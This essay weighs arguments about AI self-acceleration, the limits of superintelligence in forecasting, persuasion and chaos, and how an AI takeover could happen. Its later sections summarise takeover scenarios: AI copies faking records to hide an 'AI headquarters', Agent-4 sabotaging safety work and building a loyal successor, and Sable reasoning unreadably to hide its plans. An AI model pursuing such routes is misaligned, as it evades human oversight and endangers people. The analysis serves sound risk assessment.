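Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a large, one-time addition of AI labour could also have doubled the pace. If *r* is below 1, the pace would jump when that labour was added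 and then decline. After the acceleration of 2024, the pace seems to have stayed fairly steady for more than a year.

Suppose a certain amount of progress used to take twelve months and now takes six. The next two steps of the same size would also take six months each if the loop is not speeding itself up, but might take four months and then a little under three if it is. In the first year at the new pace, the company would complete two steps in the first case and about 2.75 in the second. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, contains both, so a single year of data can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time gain. The difference would become much clearer in the second year.

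Chan and colleagues want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, so that the start of an intelligence explosion can be detected. The fraction alone can't show that one has started, because AI could do all the research while progress slowed. The rate of efficiency gains would be much more informative if companies published it every few months together with their compute for experiments. If those gains kept getting faster, after allowing for the extra compute, that would be direct evidence that AI research was speeding itself up.

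Other changes would be earlier but weaker signs. Each index point could start to raise research productivity by enough that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration would sustain itself. Agents could also start to succeed at the work they now do worst, such as writing the code that runs models. OpenAI's November report includes the company's own version of the Epoch index. If OpenAI updated the report regularly, outsiders could compare changes in pace with changes in the share of the work that agents complete.

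## How far above human performance the world leaves room

Even if AI research speeds itself up, the systems it produces may reach a point where more intelligence hardly helps. A superintelligence would play noughts and crosses no better than a careful ten-year-old, because the child already plays perfectly. If forecasting, persuasion and strategy are similar, a large lead in intelligence would bring only a small lead in results. This argument is about the world, whereas Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a nearly round ball is about learners, so it could be true even if Chollet is wrong.

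### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that no reasoner can remove, because the outcome is random or the needed facts are unavailable. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event's real chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

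*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the event's irreducible uncertainty and the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 on average, someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. Going from good to perfect therefore improves the score by only 0.01.

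The "real chance" means the best estimate from all the facts anyone could obtain, so the limit can change as more facts become available. An election that looks like a coin toss from the published polls may look different to someone who has read both campaigns' private data.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real-world mental tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They think forecasting and persuasion have high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit. In April 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit it is unclear how much allowance the comparison should make for minor human failings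 such as impatience. But the predictions are specific enough to test, unlike most claims about the limits of intelligence.

### Forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024.

| Period | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
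|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The gap between the two teams on the summer questions, from May to August, was too small to distinguish from a tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5 per cent of the time. That figure implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

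Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September, according to the news agency AFP, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes how the summer contest changed his mind. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the matter. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck can have a large effect on the rankings.

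The leading bots are specialised systems that combine language models with tools for searching and weighing evidence. A simpler bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked only 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters in the spring Cup, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

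Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

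*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The company also suspects that the AI models copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* adds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

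Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about copying is good. A system that copies a market can match the people whose bets set the price but never outperform them. Its scores would level off near human level even if the world were far more predictable than people realise.

### A ceiling or a crossing

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, because no large test shows AI clearly ahead of a trained team. But both sides should have expected a tie at some point, because the bots' improving scores would reach the human level whether people are near the limit of accuracy or far below it. Two near-ties in a row slightly favor a ceiling, but they came only months apart, and an uncertainty of several points could easily hide a continued rise.

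We should be able to tell the two explanations apart from the results of later seasons. If the gap stays near zero through several generations of better models, a ceiling is the natural explanation. A steady bot lead of five or ten points would refute the prediction. Metaculus would need about nine times as many questions as it used in the summer to reliably detect a three-point lead.

Another test uses the existing questions and checks how far the two groups' forecasts differ. Averaging two different forecasts always gives a better Brier score than the mean of their separate scores, by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If the professionals forecast 60 per cent and the bots forecast 80, the average of 70 per cent scores 0.01 better than that mean whatever the outcome. So two equally accurate teams that often disagree this much can't be at the limit, since averaging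 their forecasts would beat both. A tie is good evidence for a ceiling only if the professionals and the bots independently reach nearly the same probabilities.

Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), translated from The Economist, asks whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. There must be some, so the question is how far away they are. A 2010 study co-written by the researcher Daniel Reeves suggests they are close, since it found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3 to 6 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests even. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals improve on blind guessing by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' improvement in sport.

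The same post includes a guess at how much better than people an AI could forecast, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The guess is based on the assumption that the best possible AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before.

| Comparable advance | Score of the best possible AI | Its average forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% |
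|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to the best team | 65 | 56% |
| From chess grandmasters to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

These gains are larger than they look. To assign an average probability of 54 per cent to events that happen, a well-calibrated forecaster would have to sort events the market prices at 50 per cent into groups with real chances of about 64 and 36 per cent (0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54). For an average of 62 per cent, the groups would be at about 75 and 25 per cent. That skill would be valuable in finance or diplomacy, but it would still leave the forecaster far from certain about outcomes. The comparisons are guesses, and the post gives only about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

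Forecasting contests also leave out the forecasts that a planner needs most. Choosing between actions means predicting what each would lead to, and nobody can score the forecasts for the actions that weren't taken. Alexander considers it an open question whether AI can make good conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Persuasion experiments

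The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because experimenters cannot ethically talk people into serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests for asking too little of their subjects. Some only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become very capable but doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives the example of a person trying to talk a dog out of a bone, who gets little help from being far more intelligent.

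Chatbots can already change people's views through conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with a chatbot before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the measured effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections.

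*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested ways to make AI models more persuasive in experiments with almost 77,000 people. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, so the ordinary versions had not reached the limit of how persuasive a model can be. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with facts and figures, and the more persuasive models also made more false claims.

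*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them. The persuader was either a person who earned a bonus for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards right answers, and also towards wrong answers that lowered their earnings.

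*AI is Not Normal Technology* says both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already false or soon will be. That seems premature for persuasion. The human persuaders in the quiz study had an incentive but no training, and the victims lost small sums over questions they were unsure of anyway. Conning someone out of their savings is harder. Still, the evidence suggests that AI persuasion isn't limited to the level of ordinary people, and it comes from models that are now old. An AI system also doesn't need to be more persuasive than the best human in any one conversation if it can hold a million conversations at once and pursue the people who respond.

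### Chaos

In some systems physics itself limits prediction. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts grow exponentially. The time for which a forecast of such a system stays useful is

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and ln is the natural logarithm. λ is the rate at which errors grow, and is unrelated to the λ for duplicated effort in Jones's equation. Measuring ten times more finely divides δ by ten, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to *T*. Each further tenfold improvement extends the forecast by the same amount.

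*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each two centimetres in radius and five centimetres from the others. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle and drifts further off course on the way to the next disk. With these dimensions, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. λ is ln(5), or about 1.6, per bounce, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches two centimetres.

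| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces one can predict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 0.1 nanometres, the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring a million times more finely adds fewer than nine bounces to the forecast, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from going much further. Heninger's estimate is generous to the forecaster because it ignores errors in the ball's speed. More thinking would not help, since the rules of motion are already simple and fully known. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes more generally that better measurement extends reliable predictions only a bit. Edward Lorenz, who discovered the "butterfly effect" in weather, concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent", in a passage quoted in Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle*.

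Barak and Edelman apply this idea to strategy. They grant that AI may surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge each piece of work soon after it is finished. But the results of running a company or a country take years to appear and depend on many people who are hard to predict. They think an elaborate model predicts such results little better than a rule of thumb, just as the best weather model a month ahead does little better than the seasonal average. So they doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

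Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. They cite Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. This is decent evidence about people but weak evidence about machines because, as Yudkowsky told Chollet, the whole human range may be narrow.

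Barak and Edelman also argue that long-range planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps, so the learner rarely sees a successful attempt. AI agents have since learned to finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks are far longer than those of the systems Barak and Edelman had in mind, but programming gives clearer feedback than a ten-year strategy. One reader of their essay objected that an AI has to find only one long-range plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists.

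A better objection is that skill can reduce the need for prediction. Heninger notes that professional pinball players do well by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a machine that plans well would make plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. Another reader, replying to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, argues that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need long forecasts.

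Suppose a player could see the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within 0.1 millimetres of its intended path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player would correct it again. The ball could stay between the disks indefinitely, and the player would never need to predict more than one bounce ahead. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but argues that such limits wouldn't stop a machine from outsmarting humanity.

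Constant correction requires an AI to observe what is happening, to have some way to intervene, and to face no opponent pushing the other way. Lawfare expects rival AI systems to make prediction more competitive, which would leave each of them trying to steer a less predictable world. Correction also fails where the first mistake is final. Chaos rules out a takeover plan that someone works out years in advance and follows to the letter, but it does much less to rule out one that adjusts as it goes.

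### Problems that take too long to solve

Other questions have definite answers that may take too long to find. The task in 3-SAT is to mark each of *n* statements true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. Checking one combination is easy, but there are 2^*n* combinations. Each extra statement doubles that number, so when trying them all, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more statements. If designing a molecule or planning a campaign contains problems like this, a superintelligence might run out of computing power not long after people do.

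Nobody has proved that such problems are this hard. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but the question remains open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that even the best method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, though the growth may be somewhat slower than with trial and error.

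That hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, which The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The title's notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

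The practical effect is small so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent were √*n*. For 10,000 statements, the number of steps would fall from one with over 3,000 digits to about 10³⁰, which would still take about 40,000 years on a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second. Mathematicians have had methods of this in-between kind for factoring large numbers for decades, and longer keys kept the encryption that depends on factoring secure. The theoretical effect is greater because many results about the hardness of other problems assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they have lost that support, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

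The episode is a reason to be cautious about supposed limits. Researchers had built on the hypothesis as if it described what any reasoner could achieve, but it reflected only what people had managed so far. The belief that P and NP differ could turn out to be wrong in the same way, though it is a weaker claim and so less likely to be false.

Even if P and NP differ, this kind of hardness concerns exact solutions to the worst cases. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, and one a few per cent longer will do. Gwern Branwen adds in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hard problems are hard for people too, and that a small advantage over rivals can matter a great deal. Hardness protects people most reliably in encryption, where an attacker needs the exact key.

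### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how much room there can be above the human level when chance plays no part and a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that a well-known formula for estimating how many prime numbers there are up to a given number is never off by much more than the square root of that number.

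The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to write a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

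Human mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, with fame and a million-dollar prize as incentives, and had failed to find a proof that existed. Nobody could have told from their failure alone whether they had reached a limit set by the world or only a limit of human ability. This is a reason not to infer a ceiling in forecasting from how well the best people do.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This collaboration fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the proper comparison is with people assisted by AI. It fits less well with the idea that people in such a team must understand the work, because people know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Experts have, however, unpacked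 an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician who called its implications "staggering".

Barak and Edelman expect people to keep control of AI advisers partly because checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is true in mathematics, where a fairly simple program can check a proof that no person could read. But a company board that received a business strategy with 250,000 pages of reasons would have no program to check them. The lack of a checker also makes it harder for an AI to become superhuman at business strategy, because the AI can't make a million attempts and keep the ones that work.

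### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought many of these limits together in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. Amodei asks the same about intelligence and names five things that can limit what it adds.

Some processes in the outside world can't be hurried, so cells and animals will still take as long to grow. Some fields, such as particle physics, lack data, and intelligence can't fully make up for that. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI couldn't predict them much further ahead than people can today. Human rules and habits, including clinical trials, also slow things down. The last limits on his list are physical laws, such as the speed of light.

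Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back most at first. Over time, a more intelligent system finds ways around some of them, for instance by inventing an experiment that uses cells in a dish instead of a live animal. Allowing for all five limits, he guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speedup would be enormous for medicine, but it is far smaller than the millionfold ratios between transistors and neurons.

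The guess assumes a well-behaved AI. Amodei notes that many of the constraints people impose are hard to get around without breaking laws or hurting people, which an AI with good aims would not want to do. A hostile AI would still be limited by the speed of chemical reactions and by missing data, but it would wait for a regulator's approval only if someone could make it wait.

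## How superior intelligence would become control

Takeover arguments often don't explain how a very intelligent machine would come to control the world. This omission matters because power depends on resources and position as well as capability, and an AI system has neither at first, since it is a program on servers that somebody else owns. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier complains that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. Several writers have tried to describe how a takeover could happen, and one group's account includes dates and a vote count.

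### From a data centre to the outside world

The routes they propose mostly come down to six.

| Route | What an AI system would gain | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Rented servers, hired help | Owners, banks or allies who let it keep its earnings |
| Persuasion | Allies, and supervisors who look away | Somebody with authority who listens |
| Computer intrusion | Computing power, secrets, control of machines | Defenders who don't notice or can't remove it |
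| Automated industry | Robots, factories, weapons | People who connect them and let it run them |
| New technology | Weapons that nobody can counter | Laboratories, materials, time for tests |
| Sheer numbers | More work than its opponents can do | Chips, electricity, copies that cooperate |

Humans currently control nearly everything in the last column, so an AI would have to buy it, steal it or be given it. The routes also support each other. Stolen computing power can run more copies of the AI, which can earn money to pay people for physical work.

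Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems could take control through their numbers, even if none were more intelligent than a person. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then run 300 million copies for a year, or about 10¹⁶ seconds of work in total. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. It is also far more than the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. Karnofsky treats 300 million as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to buy more chips.

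Karnofsky compares the AI copies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can act only through the internet. Unlike people on another planet, the copies run on servers that their owners can switch off, so they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or copies inside a company might fake their records so that the servers seemed to be doing their assigned work.

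This scenario depends mostly on the copies cooperating and keeping their headquarters. Karnofsky asks readers to assume the cooperation from the outset. The headquarters would be hard to keep, because running hundreds of millions of copies takes about as much computing power as training them did, and a site that large is hard to overlook. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could spread across many sites, or arm one so well that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries. Small sites would be easier to hide, but each would hold fewer copies.

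*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a longer story in which the AI hardly needs to hide. An American company has a system called Agent-4 that does most of its research. A weaker AI assigned to watch Agent-4 finds signs that it is sabotaging safety work. In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 makes itself useful, and within months it is advising most senior officials. It convinces the armed forces that China's AI is building terrifying weapons, so they let it into the military. By the end of 2028, special industrial zones it manages produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs make a secret bargain in 2029, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological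 weapons.

At almost every stage of the scenario, somebody gives the AI what it needs. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid relying on superhuman persuasion, and think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the scenario more believable than one in which an AI can talk anybody into anything. Because the AI depends on people's permission, they could also stop the takeover without outwitting it. In the scenario, one changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie.

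The deaths come almost three years after the vote, but the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, says December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. A takeover can therefore be rapid in that it leaves people about two months to respond, even if its visible part takes years.

The industrial chapters are less convincing. Their argument is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in under a year, so a fully robotic economy might double in size about once a year. If it began at 1 per cent of the size of the human economy, it would need nearly seven doublings to catch up. In the story, growth is faster because existing factories are converted and the robots trade with people. The machines may not need to catch up as long as they can make their own chips and electricity, but even that would take many specialised suppliers, such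 as Zeiss, whose mirrors are used in chipmaking machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize secrecy and new technology most. In their story, set in the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note from the makers of a video version, adds that Galvanic gives Sable many mathematics problems and that a pandemic eventually comes in several waves. Sable can reason in raw numbers instead of words. According to the note, today's most powerful models lack this ability, but it is plausible within a few years. Much of the story depends on this ability, because if people cannot read an AI's reasoning, they cannot detect its plans that way.

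All three accounts include disease, at least as an option, because an AI could use it to defeat people without an army. But disease alone wouldn't give the AI control of anything, and if it killed the people who run its power stations, it would soon lose electricity and shut down. This is why the robots have to come first in *AI 2027*. Any plan of this kind therefore includes a long period in which the AI depends on people who could still turn against it.

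### Chess without a queen

Many defenders of the takeover argument think these details don't matter. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. The amateur can be confident of losing without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same comparison about Agent-4's strategy, though they also describe the steps in that strategy.

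In chess, a gap in skill can be converted into odds of winning because players have Elo ratings, and every 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal compares a personal rating of about 1,100 with an estimated 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. The gap of 2,449 points gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. That confident prediction relies on many earlier games with fixed rules and equal starting forces. There is no such rating for taking over the world, and an AI that tried would begin with far fewer resources than its opponents.

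When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and swapping pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine points, titotal began with 39 points against 30. After both sides lost all their bishops and knights, it was 27 against 18, so titotal's advantage had grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win.

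Stockfish is a poor engine for this experiment because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, which is useless in a lost position. A group separate from the main Leela Chess Zero project has adapted Leela to play with missing pieces. The adapted versions are designed for good but fallible human opponents, so they steer towards complicated positions where mistakes are more likely. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* had beaten Stockfish on the first attempt when it lacked a rook, but lost badly to Leela playing without a queen.

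Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, reported results against much stronger players in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each human player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rook | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
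| No rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2,714 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, the only player to beat it overall | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Several other grandmasters and at least nine international masters tried the queen-for-knight challenge. The runner-up, international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to Leela's 32, and nobody else came near an even score. At the slow tournament in Jerusalem, nobody won a game with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90 per cent.

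Skill can clearly make up for a very large material disadvantage, much larger than titotal's first games suggested, but not for every disadvantage. People won some of these games from ordinary starting positions when they had an extra rook. Understanding the opponent well also mattered a great deal. The adapted versions of Leela had played more than a million games by December 2025, and an AI would not get that many attempts at taking over the world.

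People's time to think mattered at least as much. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones, although it moved quickly in both. On the Elo scale, that 588-point difference means slow play improved people's odds about 30-fold. If this carries over to a takeover at all, speed is one of the most dangerous things about it, and anything that gives people more time is worth a lot of resources.

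People also need skill to benefit from an advantage. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight in chess is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Nobody has practised fighting a hostile AI, so humanity could benefit less from its armies than one might expect.

Chess leaves out much of what would matter in a real conflict. titotal lists secrets, new inventions, defections and a far greater choice of strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But humans have the world's armed forces, and the AI would depend on people for electricity and servers. A reader replied to titotal that detecting the AI is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it had won. This is a serious point about a fully developed superintelligence, but it is less persuasive about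 earlier systems, which may be caught while they are still learning to hide.

### Why the cleverest people don't rule

As Chollet noted, people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and that elephants don't rule gnats, though they are more intelligent. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be only a little more intelligent than the public.

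Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the human range is too narrow for us to learn much from it, but Grace doubts that it is narrow. She puts the best and worst human chess players about 2,000 Elo points apart, and an amateur perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Machines reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997. Grace admits her figures are loose, and because chess players train for years, the spread in their results is weak evidence about the spread in their brains. Her figures are still a reason not to treat the narrow range as established.

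Grace has a better argument, similar to Levy's, that individual intelligence explains little of anyone's power. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the society around him. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the extraordinary mathematician John von Neumann among them. We shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people can.

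This objection is strong against the idea of a lone genius in a basement, but much weaker against millions of AI copies, which could amount to a society of their own. Grace accepts that AI on that scale could achieve what societies achieve. A large group of AI copies would be better compared to a disciplined organisation than to Mensa, whose members have no common purpose and can't copy themselves.

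Grace makes that comparison too, by running the takeover argument with corporations in place of AI. Corporations have goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, yet people have mostly kept them under control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct problems.

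The middle stage is plausible, and it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to resist and a time when it can kill everyone. But corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and an automated organisation would lack those checks. Corporations have also sometimes moved beyond the middle stage. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India.

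Grace's point about position still holds. An AI system can't own property or vote, and its owners collect whatever it earns. She imagines a future in which people generally distrust AI systems and give them little authority. The constant danger there is that a persuasive AI will talk someone into handing over power. *AI 2027* describes AI gaining control in a similar way.

### Whether anything could count against the argument

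A more general complaint is that no evidence could refute the case for takeover. According to AI Policy Takes' *But AI is Different*, whenever a sceptic mentions that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, or that chip shortages hold back self-improvement, the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different and would find a way around the obstacle. The same answer can be given to any objection, and the essay argues that this is why well-informed people who agree on the facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

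Barnett and colleagues, of the AI company Mechanize, make the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's aims, because developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by this logic, a colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book by noting that no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by attacking today.

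Probability theory helps to judge this exchange. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses, A and B, according to how well each predicted it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true) / (chance of the evidence if B is true)

A harmless AI and a hostile one waiting for its chance would both behave well now, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and even a billion polite conversations barely change the odds. S.K. is therefore right that good behaviour doesn't refute the theory. But it doesn't support the theory either, so anyone who is nearly certain of a takeover must be relying on something else. We dismiss the idea that a colleague's cookies are poisoned because we have long experience of colleagues and very few of them are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines.

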